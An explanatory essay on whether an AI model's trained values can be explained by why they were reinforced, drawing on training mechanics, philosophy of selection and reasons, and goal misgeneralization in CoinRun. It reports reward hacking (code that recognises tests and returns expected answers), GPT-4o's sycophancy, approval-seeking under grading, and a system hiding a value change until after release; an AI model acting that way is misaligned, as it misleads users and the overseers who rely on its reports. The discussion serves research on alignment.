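# Whether the values an AI system acquires in training can be explained by why they were reinforced

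## What it means to ask why a model has a value

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages, which give it lasting dispositions. These may include hedging when the evidence is thin, refusing certain requests, or telling people things they would rather not hear. A disposition is a value if it favours some outcomes or ways of acting over others across many situations, whether or not the model is conscious.

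Suppose a user shows a model a plan to deliver hot soup to offices by bicycle, at a price that does not cover the courier's wage. The model points this out and does not call the plan brilliant. One can explain that reply by what the developers wanted, what earned a high score in training, what the model is responding to now, or what the model says when the user asks why. These explanations can differ, and knowing what each stage of training does to the network helps show how.

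### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a higher probability to each next token in that text. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A base model might well continue the soup plan with a chapter on marketing.

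Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but applies it to conversations in which the assistant's part demonstrates a good answer. The demonstrations can come from people or from existing models, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the company updates ChatGPT. For the soup plan, a demonstration might work through the delivery costs, and it might or might not explain why the user ought to hear about them before signing a lease.

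Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstration with a score. The model writes its own responses, and a grader scores them. The grader can be a person, a test suite for code, another AI model, or a reward model. A reward model is a network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which response people would prefer. An algorithm then changes the weights, making high-scoring responses more likely and strengthening whatever in the network produced them. Broadly, reinforcement is any training update with that effect.

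The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want; Lambert calls it "at best a proxy objective". Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the intended task. The plainest examples are in code. For instance, a programmer asks for a fix to make failing tests pass, and the model writes code that recognises those tests and returns the expected answers. A less obvious example is filling a reply to the soup plan with stern, generic warnings that would fit any business.

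### What goes into the update

Many of the algorithms for this stage build on one expression, the policy gradient:

E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

- x is the prompt (here, the user's message with the soup plan) and y is one complete response to it.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model, with its present weights, writes y in reply to x. The letter stands for "policy", the usual word in reinforcement learning for whatever picks the actions.
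- ∇ log π(y | x) is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability. It is a direction: the small change to the weights that would raise the probability of y fastest.
- A(x, y) is the advantage, meaning how much better y scored than some baseline for that prompt. A positive advantage makes y more probable and a negative one makes it less so.
- E is the expected value, an average over prompts and over responses that the model itself produces.

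Training takes a small step in the direction of this average, collects new responses from the slightly changed model, and repeats.

Suppose the model writes four replies to the soup plan and the grader gives them 2, 3, 4 and 7 points. One common baseline for each reply is the average score of the others. The reply with 7 points beats its baseline of 3 by 4 points, so its advantage is +4 and it becomes more likely. The reply with 2 points falls about 2.7 short of its baseline and becomes less likely. The reply with 4 points matches its baseline, so it contributes nothing.

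The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and Lambert explains that the simpler algorithms apply the same advantage to every token. So if the winning reply opened with a greeting, got the courier's wage right and closed with a paragraph of warnings, the update raises the probability of all three, whichever part earned the high score. The effects on different properties diverge only over many replies, as properties that tend to accompany high scores become more likely on balance. The rewarded feature is the property that raised the score. It may be the correct arithmetic, or it may be the paragraph of warnings if the grader cannot check the arithmetic but can recognise a critical tone.

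The developer's reason for wanting the behaviour does not appear in the expression for the update, because the grader supplies only a number. Suppose one company cares about honesty and another fears lawsuits, but both start from the same model and use the same prompts and grader. They will end up with the same weights, apart from random differences in sampling. A developer's purposes do still shape the model, because they guide the choice of prompts, demonstrations and graders.

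OpenAI ran into this gap in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started. The company's written standard for model behaviour, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI noted that such feedback can favour agreeable responses. The company thought several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This early assessment covers changes that shipped together, so it does not isolate the effect of the ratings. Still, it seems unlikely that the developers wanted flattery, and by their own account the reward signals worked against what they did want.

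### Putting reasons into the training text

A reason can enter training if somebody writes it down and trains the model on the text. Demonstrations can carry reasons, as above, and so can synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which is further training on machine-written articles, memos or stories that present certain facts or values as true. The model is trained to predict the next token, as in pretraining, and there is no grader. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes SDF from supervised fine-tuning by the format of the data, which looks like pretraining documents in SDF and chat transcripts in supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses both in its alignment training, followed by reinforcement learning.

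*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a typical pipeline. The researchers write a description of a world in which the target belief is true and extract a list of facts from it. A language model then expands the facts into blog posts, internal memos, question-and-answer threads, news stories and academic papers, and the researchers fine-tune the target model on these documents, using about 4,600 for each described world. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 for a single fact. For the soup case, the corpus might consist of memos and press reports about a company that wants its model to give candid business advice, and its reasons for wanting this.

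Developers can teach a model a fact by training it on documents that state the fact or on chats in which the model states it. Kutasov and colleagues compared these methods by converting documents about Claude's intended character into questions and answers and training separate models on each version. The models trained on documents did better on tests of factual recall and hallucination. The researchers' explanation is that a model has already learned a lot of true information from documents, whereas chat training on unfamiliar claims could teach it that the assistant makes things up.

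A model can believe what the documents present to a greater or lesser degree, where "belief" means roughly that it consistently behaves as though the claim were true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) found that SDF often, but not always, implants beliefs that pass the paper's tests of depth. An implanted belief also may not have the effect its designers intended. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. The documents were meant to stop a model that learns to cheat its grader from becoming worse in other respects too, but they did not prevent this.

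SDF also makes a model's reasons harder to study, because the model may simply imitate the behaviour that a document attributes to models like it. In preliminary experiments reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to reward hack, without demonstrating it, could make the behaviour more or less common. The documents in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* therefore describe only what certain authorities reward, not how any AI system responds. If the model's behaviour then shifts, imitation is a much less likely explanation.

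### Four answers for one reply

In the soup example the developer's reason is honesty, and actual developers publish reasons of this kind. Anthropic presents *Claude's Constitution* as an account of the values it wants its models to have and its reasons for wanting them. The document bases the avoidance of sycophancy, for example, on concern for users' wellbeing. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid clearly unethical actions because Claude has internalised good values, and not merely because Anthropic approves.

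Someone who asks why a model has a value may want to know its operating reason, the consideration on which its behaviour now causally depends. Suppose a model warns a soup seller about a business plan. If it does so because the plan loses money, it should reply differently to a plan that makes money. The scores the model received in training explain why the disposition to give such warnings survived, much as natural selection explains why a trait persists, but they don't show what the disposition responds to now.

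| | In the soup example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer's reason**: why the developers wanted the behaviour rewarded | Honesty | Published specifications, design records, the developers' own accounts |
| **Rewarded feature**: the property of the outputs that in fact raised their score | Possibly a paragraph that sounds critical | The grader's scores for replies that differ in one property; retraining without one dataset or reward |
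| **Operating reason**: the consideration on which the behaviour now depends | Accuracy, the user's interests or the grader's approval | Replies in situations where these predict different answers; changes to the model's beliefs; suppression of components inside the network |
| **Stated reason**: the explanation the model gives | "I want you to have a realistic picture", say | The answer and any written reasoning, compared with the evidence on the operating reason |

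*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training selects among possible motivations, defines a motivation for X as a computation that favours whichever actions the model believes will lead to X. This is close to the definition of an operating reason. It is deliberately minimal, and covers both long-term goals and preferences as small as closing brackets in code. It describes how behaviour varies with circumstances and does not imply that the network contains a distinct part corresponding to the motivation. Under this definition, a model can have several operating reasons at once, some of which matter only in certain contexts.

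Any reason the model states in its reply is part of y. The grader may score it along with the rest of the reply, and the update then makes stated reasons that score well more probable. The model could therefore learn to give the developer's reason whether or not its advice depends on that reason.

### Where the candidate reasons predict different replies

None of this may matter much to a soup seller who gets a sound warning, but it matters in situations unlike those in training. Several reasons can fit the same rewards, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different behavior in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

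A user might send the soup plan and ask only for praise. If accuracy is the operating reason, the model can still praise what deserves it (bicycles are cheap to run) but will not call the business sound. If the user's interests are the reason, the model should mention the courier's wage to someone about to put their savings into the venture, despite the request. Someone who closed the business years ago and has dug out the plan as a keepsake has little to gain from a correction. If the grader's approval is the reason, the model would give whatever reply it expected to score well, so predicting that reply requires knowing what the model believes about the grader.

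That belief could easily favour praise. Thumbs-up ratings might have this effect, and so might a sensible rubric. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, instructs an AI judge to count undeserved praise and the avoidance of honest criticism as sycophancy, except when users explicitly ask for flattery or a cheerleader. If a developer trained a model with that rubric as its grader, an approval-driven model would warn ordinary users but encourage those who asked for a cheerleader. The rubric may well reflect a reasonable view of what users are entitled to request, so praise in this case would not by itself show that something had gone wrong.

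If the model has good reason to believe that nobody will score its reply, though a real user will read it and act on it, accuracy and the user's interests are still reasons to give the warning, but approval no longer is. A model that gave the warning for approval would then reply according to its other dispositions, perhaps ones left over from pretraining. Those dispositions might also favour candour, so the prediction is only that warnings become less frequent. The prediction also depends on whether the model believes it is being graded, not on whether it actually is. A model that treats every conversation as possible training would keep warning people to earn a good score, even when nobody is scoring it.

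Alternatively, the model may have learned to add a critical paragraph to any business plan, without any further goal. Giving it a good plan would test this, because the habit would produce warnings there too.

A model that is candid in one way may not be candid in another. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, in which a model echoes a user's false claim despite giving the right answer under a neutral prompt, from sycophantic praise, in which it exaggerates its praise of the user. The soup plan could elicit a third form, exaggerated praise of the work. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most of the sycophantic praise it measured was of this kind, and it allows that a model can agree without praising or praise without agreeing. A model that withholds compliments might therefore still accept the seller's false figure for the number of offices in town. If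 accuracy were the model's operating reason, it would count against both the compliment and the false figure, whereas a disposition formed around writing critical-sounding paragraphs might not lead the model to question the figure.

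## How a value produced by selection differs from one held for reasons

Polar bears have pale fur because pale bears left more offspring, and a language model may give candid business advice because candid replies scored well in training. These are selection explanations, which account for a trait by the past consequences that preserved or strengthened it. An explanation by reasons cites something the agent takes into account. For example, a model might advise a restaurant owner to stop delivering soup because the courier costs more than the soup brings in. Philosophers developed most of the theory of how these two kinds of explanation relate by thinking about animals and people, and some of their conclusions depend on features of natural selection that training lacks.

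### Selection of and selection for

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober drew a distinction using his son's toy. A closed cylinder holds a stack of discs with round holes, large in the top disc and smaller in each disc below. Balls of several sizes start at the top, and shaking the cylinder sends the smallest to the bottom. Balls of the same size share a colour, and the smallest happen to be green. The toy therefore selects green balls, but not because they are green. Sober calls this selection *for* small size, the property that caused the balls to reach the bottom, and selection *of* green balls, since those are the balls that ended up there.

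A rewarded feature is a property that training selected *for*. If a grader can recognise only a critical tone, training selects for that tone. There may also be selection *of* correct arithmetic, which the grader does not reward, if replies that sound critical also tend to get the courier's wage right.

Jerry Fodor, first alone and then with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, denied that natural selection can support this distinction when two traits always occur together. Sober took Fodor to mean that there is no fact about which trait was selected for, not just too little evidence to settle it, so even a careful experiment on the question would be pointless. Sober thought this consequence absurd enough to count against Fodor's premises. Sober's side is easier to defend for AI training, because developers can put new replies through the grader. If they submit one reply with correct arithmetic and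 a cheerful tone, and another with wrong arithmetic and a stern tone, they can tell from the scores which property the grader responds to, even if the two always occurred together in training.

### Populations and individuals

Sober also claimed that selection explains the make-up of a population but not the traits of its members. He imagined a classroom in which every child reads at third-grade level. If the school admitted only children who already could, that explains why the room contains no weaker readers, but explaining why a particular child can read requires knowing how that child learned. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, states the claim precisely: natural selection cannot explain why an organism has its traits, as opposed to "the very same individual having different traits".

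Karen Neander objected in *What Does Natural Selection Explain? Correction to Sober* (1988) that the classroom is a single round of filtering, whereas natural selection is cumulative. Suppose a light-sensitive patch of skin helps an animal to survive. Once selection has made the patch common, far more animals have a patch that a further mutation could turn into a simple eye. Selection has raised the chance that eyes appear at all, so it seems odd to say that it plays no part in explaining why an animal in that lineage has them.

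Sober's defenders can grant most of this. They can reply that if selection had gone differently, other animals would have mated and this animal would never have been born. Selection would then explain why an animal with eyes exists in its place, but not why *this* animal has eyes rather than lacking them. Whether the reply works depends on whether an individual could have had different parents, which is a metaphysical question. Critics easily miss how narrow Sober's claim is, and Helgeson argues that Bence Nanay's criticism does not address it.

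### One network, changed step by step

Gradient training avoids the puzzle about parents because there is one network throughout, and each update changes its weights. The scores partly explain why this network now warns the soup seller when it did not a thousand updates ago, as if the school had taught the children to read. Sober's restriction comes from the fact that a filter leaves whatever passes through it unchanged, which is not true of a gradient step.

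Neander's point, however, applies well to training. Suppose the model at first mentions the courier's wage in 1 reply out of 100, and in 1 out of 100 of those it then calculates the price at which the business would break even. The calculation therefore appears in 1 reply out of 10,000, and a grader that scores a few hundred replies will probably never reward it. If mentioning the wage scores well by itself and training raises its frequency to 90 in 100, the calculation will appear in about 1 reply out of 111 with no other change. The earlier rewards make the later behaviour common enough to be rewarded, so they help to explain how it arose as well as why it lasted.

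Some real filtering remains, because developers test models before releasing them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that developers commonly use signals held back from training, such as evaluation results, to decide whether to deploy a model. If a company trains five models and releases the most candid, its choice explains why the public gets a candid model but not why that model is candid, so Sober is right about this case. If the company instead uses the results to change the training and trains again, the results become part of the new model's history.

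The population could also be inside the network. The same essay treats training as selection among cognitive patterns, meaning computations that influence what the AI does. In this picture, a pattern gains influence as it becomes responsible for more of the AI's actions. The picture is useful, but it can make training look like a search through finished candidates. A commenter on *Models don't get reward*, an essay on how people talk about reinforcement learning, accepts the comparison with evolution because both processes involve small variations and repeated selection, but warns against thinking only about the selection.

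Natural selection can act on a mutation only after it appears, whereas a gradient step adjusts all the weights at once and so can strengthen a component that did little to produce the rewarded reply. Training also starts from different material. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, pretraining on human text gives current systems an early understanding of concepts like honesty and helpfulness, which makes these concepts more likely to structure their motivations. The essay acknowledges that a system could understand honesty and be unmoved by it, but reinforcement can at least attach behaviour to an existing concept of honesty, while natural selection had nothing similar to start with.

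### How a state comes to control behaviour

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) offers a way to connect the history of a disposition with what it responds to, by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. For example, if someone wires a bomb to the ignition of a general's car and the general turns the key the next morning, turning the key is the triggering cause of the explosion. The wiring is the structuring cause because it explains why turning the key produces an explosion when it would normally start the engine.

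On Dretske's view, an animal has an internal state that occurs fairly reliably when some condition holds in its surroundings, so the state indicates that condition. If a certain movement is rewarded when the condition holds, learning gives the state control over that movement. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating the condition, and because it can perform this function badly, it can misrepresent. Its content, that the condition holds, then helps explain the movement, since the state gained control of the movement because of what it indicated.

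In the soup example, the user's message activates an internal state indicating that the plan loses money, and that state causes a warning. The message is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the series of updates in which warnings scored well while that state was active. "It was rewarded for warning people" and "it registers that the plan loses money" can therefore both be true explanations of the same reply. The first explains why the state came to cause warnings, and the second explains why the system gave a warning in this case. The operating reason depends on which state controls the warning, and reinforcement might equally have put in control a state that indicates only that somebody has sent a business plan.

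Dretske did not extend this account to instinct. Some moths dive when they hear a bat's cry, and the nerve cells responsible do indicate bats. But genes connected those cells to the dive in each moth before it had heard anything, so he denied that what the cells indicate explains why an individual moth dives. This contrast between instinct and learning depends largely on the difference between populations and individuals that Sober described. Training a network counts as learning, because the updates changed the network itself in response to what happened when it produced particular outputs.

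Tying content to history in this way creates a difficulty. If someone set a second network's weights at random and they happened to match the trained network's exactly, the two would reply identically to every message. Yet on Dretske's account, only the trained network would have states whose content explains its replies. One can accept this as a theory of meaning and still want a notion of an operating reason that applies to both. If an operating reason is whatever the behaviour causally depends on now, the networks share it, and the training history is evidence about the reason but not part of it.

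### Acting for a reason

Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) is about the present in this sense. He argues that a person acts for a reason only if they have a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, they believe this action is of that kind, and the attitude and belief cause the action. He includes the causal condition because a person can have a good reason to do something but do it for a different reason. For example, a man who would like some exercise may walk to the shop only because he has run out of milk.

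An action can also be described in many ways, and a reason for doing it under one description may not be a reason under another. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same action, but he had no reason to alert anybody. Likewise, the model's reply to the soup seller is a warning, a string of about three hundred tokens and, during training, an output that raised a score. The reply raised the score, but this does not mean that the model wrote it for that purpose. That would require something in the model to favour high scores and register that this reply would get one, and both the preference and the recognition would have to help cause the reply.

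Whether language models have beliefs and attitudes in Davidson's full sense is disputed, but a functional version of this belief-attitude pair, close to what *The behavioral selection model* calls a motivation, is enough here. Davidson's account does not depend on how the attitude arose. A person may value candour because of a strict grandmother without her being part of any of their reasons for being candid.

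Davidson later recognised that being caused by a belief and a desire is not sufficient for acting for a reason. In "Freedom to Act" (1973) he describes a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it, a thought that so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he did not let go for a reason. An obvious diagnosis is that any sufficiently frightening thought would have loosened his grip, whatever action it supported. Acting for a reason seems to require that the behaviour depend on what the reason supports.

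### Reward as a cause of goals

None of this rules out that a model trained by reward will come to pursue reward. Textbooks encourage this expectation by describing reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical signal. Turner (2022) argued against it in *Reward is not the optimization target*, though a later note limits the essay to policy-gradient methods and their relatives. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward.

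Turner's main example is an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update to the network. The network's activity at those moments mostly concerns rubbish, so the updates build dispositions to notice it, pick it up and put it away. If the AI later finds out what the button does, it could press the button itself, which would make it more inclined to do so again, but nothing in its training so far has given it a disposition that favours this. If it cares about clearing rubbish and can think ahead, it has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would turn it into something that no longer clears rubbish. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and the resulting dispositions need not include one to seek reward.

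Turner first wrote that reward strengthens the computations that led up to it. He withdrew this claim in November 2022 as not true in general, and now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The correction is consistent with the fact that a gradient step can strengthen components that contributed little to the rewarded output. It also implies that what the network was computing at the time has less bearing on what it will value later.

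Turner rejects a natural objection to the rubbish example, that training keeps whatever gets high reward and so should eventually keep agents that aim at reward. By the same reasoning, evolution should have produced people who aim at inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on copies of one's genes, including through relatives), because it selected for that, but it produced people who want friends and pizza. He adds that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that goes with reward. If the agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then agents that seek red objects do just as well as agents that seek reward. Sober would call this selection *of* agents that reach red objects, but the argument doesn't depend on the wording. Turner also points out that real agents don't meet the conditions of the theorems on which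 certain algorithms must arrive at a policy that maximises reward. Real agents cannot try everything, and one that did try every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

The main objection concerns cases where the reward and the task diverge during training itself. Suppose a coding model's score depends on 100 tests, of which 4 are wrong. A model that aims to write correct code will pass 96, while one that aims at the score, and can tell what output each test requires, will pass all 100. Over enough updates the gradient should favour the second aim, at least in a model that understands its situation well. Turner's equivalence holds only if reward and task coincide, and graders are seldom accurate enough for that. *The behavioral selection model* adds that a model with a collection of narrower motivations does badly in an unfamiliar training environment, whereas one that already aims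 at reward can work out what to do.

This shows that there is pressure towards reward-seeking, but not how much reward-seeking results. According to the same essay, many current models probably finish training without some of the reward hacks their graders would have favoured, because they never happened to try them. People's lack of interest in genetic fitness is also weaker evidence than it looks, since much besides reward shapes the human brain.

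Pretraining, however, makes Turner's position harder to defend. He argued partly that an agent will form other values before it has any thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. But a language model learns a good deal about reward from its pretraining data, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner said in 2022 that he had not analysed this case, and he has since stopped applying that part of his argument to language models. His logical point still holds that a goal can result from reward without being a goal *of* getting reward. His forecast that reward will not become a trained model's primary goal is an empirical claim, and researchers have begun to measure reward-seeking by changing what models believe about their graders.

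*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the process that shapes an agent's dispositions from the process by which the agent pursues things when it acts. The difference is easiest to see once training stops and a model's weights no longer change, because only the second process continues. People keep learning all their lives, so the two processes overlap in them, which may be why the two are so easy to confuse.

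### When a value's origin counts against it

Philosophers have asked whether human moral beliefs are in doubt because evolution produced them, and the same question applies to values produced by reward. Arguments that answer yes are called debunking arguments. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) introduces them with a thought experiment adapted from Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover that somebody once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The discovery removes your justification, because the pill would have worked whatever grew in Australia, but it does not show that the belief is false. One species of baobab is in fact native there.

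Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) sets out the general form, with a causal premise about where a belief came from and an epistemic premise that its source does not track the truth. Applied to a model's candour, the argument would run:

1. The model treats candour as important because candid replies scored well.
2. Whatever determined those scores had nothing to do with whether candour is important.
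3. So the scores give no support to the view that candour is important, and without other support the model has no justification for holding it.

The target is strictly a judgement about the value rather than the value itself, because a bare disposition to speak frankly is neither justified nor unjustified.

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) is the best-known argument of this kind. It is directed at moral realists, who think that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes. Natural selection has greatly influenced what humans value, and realists have to say how that influence relates to the moral truths. If they say there is no relation, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for human values to be anywhere near the truth. If they say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truths, they are offering a scientific hypothesis.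 Street thinks it is a poor one, because caring for one's children helped spread one's genes whether or not it was right. She concludes that moral truths depend on our attitudes. Her argument therefore debunks values only for those who share the realist's assumption.

An old objection to all such arguments is that they commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. The objection is weak against the pill case, where the conclusion was only that the belief had lost its support. But it does show that these arguments have a limit, since they don't weaken independent grounds for a belief. Someone who took the pill and then looks up baobabs in a botanical guide is justified again. Similarly, if there are good grounds for candour that don't depend on the scores, such as the fact that people lose their savings on bad plans, the history of reinforcement doesn't weaken those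 grounds.

The other reply is to reject the second premise, since some selection does track good reasons. Nobody chose genetic fitness as the standard for human values, whereas developers choose a grader, usually because they think it will favour something worth having. Training against a test suite that rejects wrong code reinforces habits that produce correct code, so learning that a programmer's carefulness survived because of such tests should make one trust it more. Learning that a trait survived because flattered users gave it a thumbs-up does not provide the same reason for trust. The strength of a debunking argument against a trained value depends on how well the grader distinguished good behaviour from bad on the prompts used in training, not on what the developers meant it to reward.

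When the argument is global, aimed at all of someone's values at once, it also casts doubt on any standard used to check those values. Dale and Saad make this point about an argument that evolution has left human values deeply and irremediably mistaken. Telling an AI to follow the true moral theory would not avoid the problem, they argue, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement. They consider global arguments the least plausible, partly because rejecting such an argument may be more reasonable than overhauling most of what one believes. A local argument, such as one against bias towards one's own group, leaves other values that can be used to correct the mistake.

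### What debunking means for alignment

Dale and Saad are mainly concerned with the consequences for AI systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if their values are wrong. If some human values lose their support, developers may have to reconsider which values to give such a system. For example, people might exclude digital minds' preferences from a collective decision because of a bias that evolved for unrelated reasons, and a debunking argument could remove the justification for excluding them. A debunking argument can matter even if it is unsound, since it can reasonably lower confidence in a moral view without refuting it.

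A capable system could also change its values after coming across these arguments. Dale and Saad doubt that developers can prevent this by removing the relevant facts from its training data. The premises are scattered through large amounts of text, and a system that noticed the gap might infer that somebody had hidden an argument because it would justify changing its values. If a system encounters such arguments only after release, the values it showed in training may not last.

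Training the system on debunking arguments also has problems. A system that accepts all of them will soon lose the values its developers intended, and Dale and Saad expect that a highly capable system would not ignore all of them for long. So it has to learn which ones to accept, and it may accept the wrong ones. It might rightly give up a prejudice against other species because it came from tribal feeling, but then also give up the special concern people have for family and friends. It might also hide a change in its values until after its release if revealing the change would prevent the release.

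A model could apply this reasoning about the evolution of human values to its own values. It can read that developers reinforced its candour with a reward model, and that reward models have known flaws. Learning this should not make it drop candour, but it should be able to notice that some of its habits came from a flawed reward model. The better response is to ask what reasons support the value, apart from its having been reinforced.

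### Holding a reinforced value for reasons

A parent rewards a child with stickers for brushing her teeth. At thirty she still brushes them, but to avoid fillings. The stickers can explain how she acquired the habit even though she now keeps it for a different reason. Similarly, a value instilled by reward can come to depend on reasons that played no part in the rewarding. If a model already understands those reasons, the value might depend on them from the first training update.

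Accounts of selection can overlook an AI's ability to reflect on its values. A system that can reflect may endorse a value its graders happened to favour, or find no reason to hold it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes the effect of reflection and deliberation on an AI's motivations as the model's most important omission.

The brushing habit also suggests that we can tell whether a value rests on a reason by seeing what happens when the reason goes away. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), describes attitudes that a fully rational person would give up if they judged that no good reasons supported them. If a dentist convinces the woman that brushing straight after orange juice wears down the enamel, and she starts to wait half an hour, she was brushing for the sake of her teeth. If she carries on as before, her habit may not depend on that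 reason.

Suppose the soup seller rebuts the objection about wages by explaining that the courier is his brother, who owns the bicycle and works for free. A model that gave the warning because the plan loses money should redo the calculation and report if the plan now breaks even, whereas a model with a habit of sounding critical will find something else to criticize.

The model should change its answer only if the rebuttal is good. A sycophantic model also changes its answer when a user pushes back, so it can look open to argument in a single exchange. The seller should therefore also try a bad reply, such as saying he has a really good feeling about Thursdays. A model that responds to reasons would change its answer after the reply about the brother but not after the one about Thursdays.

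A value that survives a good rebuttal may still rest on reasons. It may have several, so that removing one leaves the others in place, or its reason may support a general policy rather than each individual act. Suppose someone never lies because she knows she easily talks herself into exceptions, and she believes that exceptions tend to spread. A clever argument for lying today won't move her, because it doesn't address her reason for the policy. To test whether her honesty depends on that reason, one would have to challenge her belief that exceptions spread. A rebuttal given to a model must likewise address the reason the value is supposed to rest on. The test should then check whether the model's behaviour changes, because a model can learn to say it has changed its mind if saying so is rewarded.

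## Why reward alone does not settle which reason is learned

Suppose two models write exactly the same replies to every business plan in training. One warns the soup seller because the plan loses money, and the other because it expects a warning to score well. The grader gives them the same scores, so the scores don't favour either model. This is the underdetermination argument. An episode is one complete run of a task, from the prompt to the last action, and it is scored if its result feeds back into training. Two policies that produce the same outputs with the same probabilities in every scored episode earn the same average reward, whatever they would do outside those episodes.

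*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument. It considers two objectives that have the same optimal policies in every training situation. In at least one other situation, any policy that is optimal for the second objective does very badly on the first. A training procedure that guarantees only that the agent is capable and optimal for the first objective in training may therefore produce an agent that pursues the second. The proof shows that such an agent exists and would meet this guarantee, but not how likely training is to produce it.

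Different reasons for acting can earn the same reward in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that which one a network learns depends partly on chance, such as its random starting weights, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network design and training algorithm to reach some solutions more readily than others. Two networks with the same score can be updated differently, because the policy gradient also depends on each network's current weights.

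### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard illustration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a platform video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the episode, and nothing else earns points. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so an agent would earn the same reward whether it went to the coin or just went right.

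The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded. The agent had only ever been rewarded for getting the coin, so the reward itself was not flawed.

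An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often, so raw success rates are misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

The agent's behavior fit "go to the wall" as well as "go right", so Langosco and colleagues tested the difference by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which suggests it had learned to go right. The agent also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Two parts of the same system had therefore learned different substitutes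 for the coin from the same training.

The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and doing it in a larger share helped further. The reward was the same throughout. The randomly placed coins helped because going right no longer always earned the reward.

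### Prior odds and the episodes that separate two rules

A toy calculation shows what the network's prior tendencies contribute and what the training data contribute. It is an idealisation, not a law of gradient descent. Suppose that before training, the odds are 9:1 that the agent will end up with the unintended rule, "go right", and not the intended one, "go to the coin". Suppose also that each episode in which the rules disagree favours the intended rule by 4:1. After n such episodes, the odds for the unintended rule are:

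9 × (1/4)ⁿ to 1

| Episodes in which the rules disagree | Odds, unintended to intended | Chance of the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9:1 | 10% |
| 1 | 9:4 | 31% |
| 2 | 9:16 | 64% |
| 3 | 9:64 | 88% |

An ordinary level, with the coin at the far right, fits both rules equally well, so it multiplies the odds by 1. Training on a million of these levels may make the agent very good at jumping, but the odds stay at 9:1 against the intended rule. Two episodes with the coin elsewhere are enough to change the odds to 16:9 in its favor.

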